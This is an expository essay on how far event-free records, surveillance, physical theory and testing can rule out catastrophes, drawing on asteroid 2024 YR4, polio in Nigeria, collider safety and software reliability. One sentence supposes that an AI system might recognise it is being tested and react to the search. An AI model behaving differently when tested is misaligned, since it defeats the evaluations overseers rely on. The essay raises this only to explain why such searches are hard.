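Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide, far too small to threaten humanity, but its changing impact probability shows how such forecasts work. The chance of a collision on 22 December 2032 passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning about an asteroid, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Strickland (2026) recounts in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* that the probability peaked at 3.1% before further observations ruled out a collision.

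The rise in the impact probability was justified. Early observations of an asteroid leave a long strip of places where it might be on the dangerous date. If the strip is 1.2 million kilometres long and lies across the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, the Earth covers about 1% of it. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the Earth covers about 3%. The next observations may shorten the strip so that it misses the Earth, and the probability then falls to practically zero.

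If the estimates are well calibrated, an asteroid with a 1% estimated chance of hitting Earth has about a one in three chance of later reaching 3%, and 97 out of every 100 that reach 3% will miss. The tripling of the estimate for 2024 YR4 would therefore have been no reason to expect it to keep rising.

Astronomers then ruled out an impact on the Moon as well. By June 2025, the chance of a lunar impact on the same date was 4.3%, and the asteroid had become too faint for ordinary telescopes. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for another look, according to the European Space Agency's statement *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. But the James Webb Space Telescope observed it in February 2026, and the new orbit passes about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that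 these observations rule out an impact on either the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

A few measurements can therefore settle a question that seemed very uncertain. *Newsletter November 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, describes how radar observations did this in March 2021 for Apophis, a larger asteroid that will pass very close to the Earth in 2029. The observations reduced the uncertainty in its position at that encounter from hundreds of kilometres to a few, and ruled out the remaining impact scenarios, including one in 2068.

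But astronomers have to find an asteroid before they can rule out an impact. In November 2024, no known asteroid had a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, because astronomers had not yet discovered 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance later rose above 1%.

### When the hazard can hide

Poliovirus is harder to search for than an asteroid, because most of the people it infects have no symptoms. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Even if doctors report every paralysed child, the chance that 600 infections produce no reported case is (1 − 1/200)^600, or about 5%.

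Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, used computer simulations to find out how long a population must go without a paralytic case before anyone can be confident that poliovirus is gone. In a population of 200,000, the probability of continuing silent infection could still be as high as 38% after two years without a case. It took more than three years to reach 95% confidence. After five years, the probability could still be between 0.1% and 1%.

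Vaccination makes this harder. As it reduces the number of infections, the usual gap between paralytic cases gets longer. A gap of a given length is then weaker evidence that the virus is gone, and the country has to wait longer to be sure.

When the Americas became the first region certified free of wild poliovirus, in 1994, the commission in charge required at least three years without a confirmed case, adequate surveillance and vaccination coverage above 80%, according to CDC, the US public health agency. *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3* (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule as at least three years without finding the virus, under surveillance sensitive enough to meet the certification standard.

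Three years is a minimum. According to *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, the last known case of type 2, one of the three types of wild poliovirus, was in 1999, but the global commission did not declare that type eradicated until 2015.

The surveillance condition is essential because Eichner and Dietz's simulations assumed that every paralytic case would be detected. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* that the commission now checks surveillance district by district. In countries where the virus is endemic, it checks whether clinics report at least two cases of paralysis from other causes a year for every 100,000 children under 15. Such cases occur whether or not polio is present, so a district that reports none is probably missing them. The commission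 also checks whether doctors collect usable stool samples from at least 85% of reported cases, and whether laboratories find related viruses in at least half of the sewage samples.

### Nigeria's 23 months

Nigeria had a case of wild polio on 24 July 2014, then a long period without any. On 25 September 2015, officials announced that the country had interrupted transmission, as *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* recounts. Two models of northern Nigeria suggested that one year without a case was enough to be confident that transmission had stopped, while more general models suggested that it might take three years or more.

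Nightingale and colleagues describe another model, based on data up to March 2015, that estimated an 84% probability that the virus had been eliminated. It also estimated a more than 99% chance that surveillance would detect a case by the end of 2015 if the virus was still there. With no case detected by then, anyone who accepted both figures would have been at least 99.8% sure in January 2016 that the virus was gone.

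In July 2016, polio reappeared in Borno, a state in north-east Nigeria where conflict had cut off many communities. Genetic analysis weakly linked the virus to one last detected in the region in 2013, so it had probably been circulating unseen rather than arriving from abroad. Most of the error in concluding that polio was gone came from overestimating the probability of detecting it, because the virus had survived where health workers were least able to look.

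Nightingale and colleagues later tried to estimate that probability by multiplying the chances of each step between an infection and a positive test. The infection has to cause paralysis (0.5%), the case has to be reported (about 90%), doctors have to collect good samples (close to 99% on average), and the laboratory has to detect the virus (97%). Together these give about one chance in 230 that any single infection is detected this way. Testing sewage can reveal infections without symptoms, but on average only about 3% of people in a district lived near a sampling site.

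From 2014 to 2016, surveillance had an estimated chance of only 5% to 9% a month of finding the virus if at least one district had an infection rate of 1 in 100,000. At 7% a month, the search formula gives a likelihood ratio of 0.93^23, or about 0.19, after 23 months without a detection. Starting from even odds, that leaves about a 16% chance that the virus was still present. The full model gave 15%, or an 85% probability that Nigeria was free of the virus.

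No further cases were detected after 2016. By August 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped, the same model gave a 98% probability of freedom from infection.

Nightingale and colleagues take the two periods as support for their method. The results look sensible, but two outcomes already known are a weak test, and the answer depends on choices within the model. With a threshold of 1 infection in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the model would have given high confidence by the middle of 2015, when the virus was still spreading. The model also treats reports of paralysis and sewage tests as independent, although a conflict can disrupt both. Reported paralysis rates stayed above the target in the vast majority of districts during those years, so the routine checks could not reveal the problem.

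### How long a clear result lasts

A search that finds no hazard is evidence about the world at the time of the search. Using it as a forecast also requires knowing how quickly the hazard could appear or change.

Forecasts of asteroid orbits become unreliable slowly and mostly predictably. How long a forecast stays reliable varies by asteroid, but it can be calculated. The asteroid 2003 QO104 will pass the Earth in 2220, and nobody can predict the order of its encounters after that. For 1994 PC1, the same problem begins with an encounter around 2525. Some other asteroids stay predictable for thousands of years.

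Poliovirus can return much sooner. Nightingale and colleagues assumed a chance of about 1 in 1,000 each month that someone would bring it back into Nigeria. If surveillance has a 10% chance of detecting an infection each month, the risk of reintroduction alone keeps the chance of an undetected infection at about 0.9%, so confidence that the virus is absent can never rise much above 99%, however long surveillance finds nothing. Without vaccination and continued testing, a certificate would lose its value within years. Kew and colleagues report that imported virus caused outbreaks in Europe in 2010 and in the Western Pacific in 2011, after both regions had been certified free of polio. Surveillance detected the outbreaks and health workers stopped them.

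A search may go out of date even faster if people can create the hazard. The search at the beginning of this section reduced the probability of a hazard from 10% to 0.55%. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone creates the hazard afresh, the new risk exceeds the remaining 0.55% within seven months. A thorough inspection of every laboratory in the world this year could not show that nobody will build a dangerous pathogen in the next decade.

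Searchers also need to know what they are looking for and how often their search would find it if it were there. Astronomers can test a survey on artificial asteroids, and health officials can check whether clinics report other kinds of paralysis. For a hazard that nobody has ever seen, there may be nothing similar to test the search on, so any figure for s is partly a guess. Estimating s is even harder if the hazard, unlike an asteroid, can react to the search, as an AI system might if it recognised that it was being tested.

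## Arguments from physical theory and the chance that they are wrong

Physicists sometimes claim to rule out a catastrophe from theory alone, without relying on searches or on the number of years that have passed without one. If the laws of physics don't allow a process, it will not happen next year or in a million years. No event-free record could support so strong a claim. But the claim is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and physicists make mistakes.

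### Could a bomb ignite the air?

During the Second World War, Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. They dismissed the danger. Teller co-wrote the official analysis, dated 1946, with Emil Konopinski and a third physicist, Marvin.

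Air is mostly nitrogen. At extreme temperatures, nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to react, and the energy they release heats the surrounding air. The hot air also loses energy because its electrons emit radiation, which escapes through the transparent atmosphere. The reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the radiation removes it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed nearly the worst case, that practically every high-energy collision causes a reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but at its smallest, at over 100 billion degrees, losses were still about 1.6 times gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb fuel, even if every atom had split. The report's summary, quoted in Discover's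 *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that in so large an explosion the electrons would lose further energy to light, making a chain reaction in air "impossible".

The report nevertheless ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes this as a sign that the project tested a bomb in July 1945 without having settled the question. The report came after the test, so it is poor evidence of what the physicists believed beforehand. But the calculation was limited to simple ways for the burning to spread, and the report mentions a "distant" chance that the burning might sustain itself in some more complicated way.

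In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published a probability for this danger. She reported that Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, had been willing to accept a risk of up to three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing in the 1946 analysis that could have produced such a figure. Bethe, whom Kent contacted in 2000, suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. The physicists had compared energy gains with energy losses. To get a probability from that comparison, they would have had to estimate how likely it was to be wrong, and they did not.

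### What a collider might do

The same problem came up with particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. The debate began with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and moved to the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. People feared three kinds of disaster.

One concern was that a collision in a particle collider might set off vacuum decay, the drop of empty space into a lower-energy state. Another involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. Kent lists the conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, and some of it would have to carry a negative charge, because nuclei repel positively charged lumps. The collider would have to make such a lump, and the lump would have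 to survive being slowed down by the matter around it. It would then have to absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet.

The third fear was a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth from the inside. In ordinary physics, gravity between particles is much too weak for a collider to make one. Some theories add extra dimensions of space that would strengthen gravity at tiny distances and make such black holes possible. Even then, physicists expect a black hole that small to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed directly.

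In 1999, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, this only brought more questions from the media. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three others to review the dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), Jaffe, Busza and colleagues judged the theoretical case against strangelets strong enough by itself, but they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory and found it in cosmic rays.

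### The cosmic-ray argument

Some cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the report of CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, estimates that about 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce a total of about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors over their planned lifetimes. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, with its larger surface, about a billion.

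This is an event-free record in which the trials are collisions instead of years, and it is far longer than any record people could compile by waiting. For vacuum decay, these collisions closely match those in the collider, because the decay would spread at the speed of light regardless of how fast the colliding particles were moving.

Even if cosmic rays have produced strangelets or black holes for billions of years without harm, that would not show that slower ones made in a collider are harmless. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is practically at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and may pass through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a product could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

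Jaffe and colleagues based their bound on the Moon, which has no atmosphere and whose surface contains iron, a fairly heavy nucleus. But a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar rock before it slowed down enough to do damage, so they had to make an assumption about strangelet speeds. Dar, De Rújula and a colleague instead used collisions between cosmic rays in open space, where some products would be slow. Any strangelets would eventually drift into stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to be common. That argument assumes that strangelets last long enough to reach a star. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) pointed to possible flaws in both bounds, though these do not affect the theoretical arguments.

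By 2008, RHIC had been running for several years, and Ellis and colleagues could also argue from its measurements. These fit a simple model in which particles emerge as if from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would be held together only weakly, so they compare the chance of one forming at RHIC to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. LHC collisions would be at least as hot, and the protons and neutrons needed to build a strangelet would be more thinly spread, so strangelets should be even less likely than at RHIC.

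### Why white dwarfs matter

Giddings and Mangano (2008) give the fullest answer to the objection about speed in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They think stable microscopic black holes almost certainly cannot exist, both because of Hawking's calculation and because quantum theory implies that anything two colliding particles can create can also decay back into ordinary particles. A microscopic black hole would do so within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They then consider what would happen if all of this were wrong.

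Most such black holes would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Physicists understand well how matter slows charged particles. The Earth would stop charged black holes up to about half the greatest mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Since both bodies have lasted for billions of years, charged black holes must be harmless. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be neutral as well as stable. But black holes would lose their charge through a process that rests on quantum principles similar to those behind Hawking radiation, so it is hard to see how a black hole could lose its charge but not emit Hawking radiation.

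Giddings and Mangano suppose that this happens too. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through both the Earth and the Sun, so their survival is no longer evidence that such black holes are harmless. The danger now depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is greater, the Earth could be in danger much sooner.

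White dwarfs cover the second case. These burnt-out stars have about the mass of the Sun but are only the size of the Earth, so they are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. On very pessimistic assumptions about cosmic rays, a suitable white dwarf would still collect more than 5,000 such black holes in 10 million years. They would grow roughly 19,000 times faster there than in the Earth and, in the slowest of the main cases, would destroy the star within about 80 million years. Giddings and Mangano name eight suitable white dwarfs, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. They had to choose heavy stars with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they arrive.

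The survival of these stars rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth is safe anyway below 20 nanometres, so the two arguments together leave no dangerous value. Neutron stars, which are far denser, provide a partial backup. Their strong magnetic fields impede most cosmic rays, but a neutral black hole created in a companion star could cross the field unhindered.

Giddings and Mangano conclude that black holes produced at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) pose no risk "of any significance whatsoever", and Ellis and colleagues adopt their analysis. In one scenario with two extra dimensions, a trapped black hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so the absence of a catastrophe since the LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010 is almost no evidence against this danger.

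### What bound should anyone have demanded?

The physicists who reviewed RHIC estimated upper bounds on the strangelet risk. Dar and colleagues' bound was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. Jaffe and colleagues' bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. Kent asked whether such bounds are small enough to be acceptable.

Kent answers by calculating expected deaths. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. He thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders. Dar's co-author De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replies that society normally treats a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as a certain loss of the expected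 amount, which is why people buy insurance.

Some of the physicists' remarks suggest that they had not thought through what their risk bounds implied. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 in a billion a year allows a chance of up to 63% that it would destroy the Earth in that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this claim after Kent objected, but as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation based on the revised report.

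Kent based a better standard on British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the yearly chance of certain accidents, typically killing around five people, to about one in a million. A disaster that kills 6 billion people is about a billion times worse, so the same policy implies a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count equally, and 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, the loss is another 10 million times greater and the limit falls to 10⁻²².

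The bounds from the Moon's survival are also weaker than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that each bound is the risk at which the Moon would, on average, have suffered one catastrophe by now. At that risk, the Moon would still have a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is not surprising. By the rule of three, a bound with 95% confidence would be three times as high.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is lower than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent answers that a company whose product killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die naturally. He takes more seriously the objection that physics has benefits, some of which might one day save lives. Those benefits could justify accepting a risk, but they would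 not make it negligible.

None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous, because an upper bound is compatible with a risk of exactly zero, which current theory predicts. Kent deliberately leaves the theoretical arguments aside. But if the bounds from the Moon and the stars are too weak, confidence that RHIC was safe has to come mainly from theory, so it matters how often such arguments are wrong.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

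In a talk at Oxford, Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to believe that any human argument is that reliable. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain how to account for the chance that such an argument is wrong.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases, so

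P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X if A), the risk on the assumption that its own argument is right. Suppose it claims a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think that even then a catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

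which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had claimed 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the total would still be one in a million, because a more extreme claim does nothing to reduce the chance that the argument is wrong.

The correction matters only when the claimed risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty about an argument can move an estimate in either direction, but an estimate of one in a billion has practically no room to fall. They also apply the reasoning to their own method, and conclude that even someone 90% sure the method is wrong should put the risk in the example at about one in 10 million, a hundred times what the report claims.

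### How often scientists are wrong

Ord and colleagues first look at retractions as evidence of how often scientific papers are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions follow honest errors. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher.

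*Probing the Improbable* distinguishes errors in an argument's calculation, model and underlying theory. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Dar and colleagues needed around 30 steps to reach their bound on the risk from strangelets. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the bound.

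The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 its designers at Los Alamos had predicted, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The failed prediction is uncomfortably similar to the atmospheric calculation, which was also made by weapons physicists and depended on knowing which nuclear reactions matter. The 1946 report was better protected against such a mistake because it deliberately exaggerated the reactions it considered, but this doesn't help with a reaction that nobody has considered.

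Theories can also be wrong. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Today's estimate is 4.5 billion years. Kelvin could not have allowed for the heat from radioactivity, which no one had discovered yet.

The RHIC collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety case ignored observation selection effects, and offered a corrected bound of 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues count this as a serious flaw that was found and fixed. But in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent notes that the corrected bound assumes colliders are 1,000 times less dangerous than natural collisions, although Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only ten. And if Teruji Thomas is right that evidence from our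 survival needs no correction for these effects, the original safety case may not have been flawed in this respect.

These error rates are a rough guide at best. Physics papers differ from drug charts, and a review by several experts should catch more mistakes than staff on a busy ward do. Still, a chance of error below one in a million would be extraordinary for a long argument about phenomena nobody has observed.

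### Is the risk given a flaw just a guess?

The least certain number in the calculation is P(X if not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. With the same claimed risk of one in a billion and 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the total risk depends on P(X if not A) as follows.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
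| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a million is an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from a collider. But leaving the number out is also a guess, because the reported risk is roughly right only if the risk given a flaw is about one in a million or less. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues more generally that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice.

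If a safety argument fails, we can still do somewhat better than guess by using what else we know about the hazard. A strangelet disaster would still require all five of Kent's conditions. Someone who gave each condition a 1 in 10 chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would estimate the risk at 1 in 100,000 if the argument is flawed and about 1 in 90 million overall.

The chance that an argument is flawed also depends on what counts as a flaw. Flaws are common if every misprint counts, but they rarely matter. Errors that destroy the whole argument are rarer and more worrying. Combining the frequency of all flaws with the danger of these fatal errors would exaggerate the total risk.

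Ord and colleagues seem to me too severe on this point about the LHC. They suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000. For the risk to be acceptable, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, and they call it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument.

However, a flawed proof of safety does not make a disaster likely, and the list of strange conditions a disaster would require is the kind of argument they ask for. Their stronger point is that someone has to make that argument openly, because the safety report does not contain it.

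Ord and colleagues answer the common objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They argue that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways in which it might be dangerous.

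### How independent arguments help

A second argument lowers the total risk if it can still hold when the first one fails. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the flaws are independent, and a catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if every argument were flawed. The part of the risk that comes from flawed arguments is then one in a million with one argument, one in a billion with two, and one in a trillion with three.

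Giddings and Mangano argue that the black holes should evaporate, and that if they don't, they should keep their charge and stop harmlessly in the Earth or the Sun. If they also lose their charge, the white dwarfs show that they cannot grow fast enough to threaten us. Ord and colleagues praise this structure, and it is a much better reason for confidence than Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰.

But arguments, like repeated searches, can share a weakness, and adding more arguments with the same weakness does not protect against it. Kent warns that theoretical arguments and bounds from astronomy are not fully independent, because deriving the bounds also requires theory. The white dwarf argument relies on well-tested physics at larger scales, which protects it from errors about Hawking radiation, but it still assumes that cosmic rays create whatever the LHC could create. The reviewers were not fully independent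 either, since Mangano belonged to the LHC Safety Assessment Group that endorsed his own paper, and four of the group's five members worked at CERN.

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it. They also suggest testing a safety argument on predictions that are easier to check. Ellis and colleagues planned such a test for strangelets. The first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would show whether the furnace model still held at higher energies, long before the collider had produced most of the collisions that the model was supposed to show were safe.

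## Testing engineered systems, including AI

Physicists could argue that a collider was safe because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Engineers who build a flight-control computer have no such natural record, and no theory predicts where a programmer has made a mistake. Testing works well for finding common faults, but for the most dangerous uses, the acceptable failure rate is so low that nobody could run a test long enough to confirm that the system meets it.

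### A billion hours

The best-known reliability requirement comes from civil aviation, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also mentions a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours. Even if one system only just met the aviation standard, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

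Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such software would have to be tested to measure its reliability. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are present from the start, and failures are random because the inputs that expose those faults arrive by chance. If every input is equally likely to cause a failure, the arithmetic for a run of failure-free inputs is the same as for a run of event-free years.

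One example is a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once, about as many as developers could usually afford, cuts the wait to a billion hours, or 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets its target would take about three times as long, with no failures.

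Slow systems can avoid this problem. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each response in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and cannot be slowed down.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an assessor has no prior opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the assessor should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, as in Laplace's rule. To give it an even chance of running for a million more after the same test, the assessor must practically believe before the test begins that it will run that long.

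### Debugging, backups and proofs

Testing can take too long even if developers repair the faults they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli examined this approach using data on six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The flight requirement is equivalent to about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet that requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

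Testing and repair improve reliability more slowly over time because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analyse a command and control system in which the total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

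Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one may work when the other fails. If each version fails on one input in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10 billion. But some inputs are harder than others. Suppose all the failures occur on the hardest 0.1% of inputs, where each version fails 1% of the time. Each version still fails on one input in 100,000 overall, but both fail on one in 10 million, a thousand times as often as independence would imply. Experiments with real programs have also found that a second version helps much less than it would if failures were independent.

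Mathematical proof can show that a design has a certain property without long tests. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If 20 earlier products all met the standard, Laplace's rule still leaves a 1 in 22 chance that the next one won't.

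Careful developers have been wrong before. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recalls that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Even so, Western aviation regulators accept evidence that developers followed good practice, without statistical proof that the software meets the billion-hour standard. Britain's nuclear regulator also wants independent checks, including statistical tests, but it usually applies this approach to systems with less extreme targets, because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection.

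### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same arithmetic for self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 motor vehicle deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticized Kalra and Paddock for citing neither of the 1993 papers.

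That assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they did cause some, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, for about 400 years, to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

Less severe events are much easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate for self-driving cars is no higher. But their injury rate may not predict their death rate, because the known ratio between the two comes from human drivers, and a computer might make different mistakes.

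### The most pessimistic reasonable prior

Engineers know something about a system before they test it, such as how simple the design is and how thoroughly they have reviewed it. A Bayesian can put this knowledge into the prior, but a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody's knowledge is that detailed. Analysts often fill the gap with a mathematically convenient distribution, and their conclusion may then depend on which one they chose.

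In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors specify only the features of the prior that they can defend. The analyst considers every prior with those features and reports the most pessimistic result.

In the version that Bishop and colleagues use, the one fixed feature is P, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all and so will never cause a mishap. Suppose the system has run for some time without a mishap, and we want to know the chance that it will run k times as long again without one. If x is the chance that a faulty system would have got this far, the answer is

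(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the analyst uses the value that gives the lowest answer. With P at 90% and k at 5, that value is 0.69 and the answer is 94%. The worst case is a moderately dangerous system, because a very dangerous one would probably have failed already and a nearly harmless one would probably not fail later.

Bishop and colleagues calculate the P an assessor needs for different levels of confidence.

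| Further safe operation, relative to the record so far | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| One fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| One twenty-fifth as long | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |

A failure-free record adds a great deal to an assessor's confidence in a short forecast, but almost nothing when the forecast is 100 times as long as the record. An assessor who initially gave a 50% chance that the system had a dangerous fault can be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a further period one fifth as long as the record.

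### Letting the fleet grow

Bishop and colleagues use this to decide how quickly a company should introduce a new vehicle. The company starts with a small fleet, and each period of safe operation justifies a longer period. They use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that the evidence supports at a chosen level of confidence.

Suppose a company runs five driverless vehicles in a mine for two years, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. With P at 92%, it can be 95% confident that the next 600 vehicle-months will also be free of mishaps. That is ten years of operation for the same five vehicles. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will reach 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

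Extending the operation can raise the total risk above 5%, but not above 8% however long the vehicles run, because, as with the mixed priors for event-free records, there is a chance, here 92%, that no dangerous fault exists.

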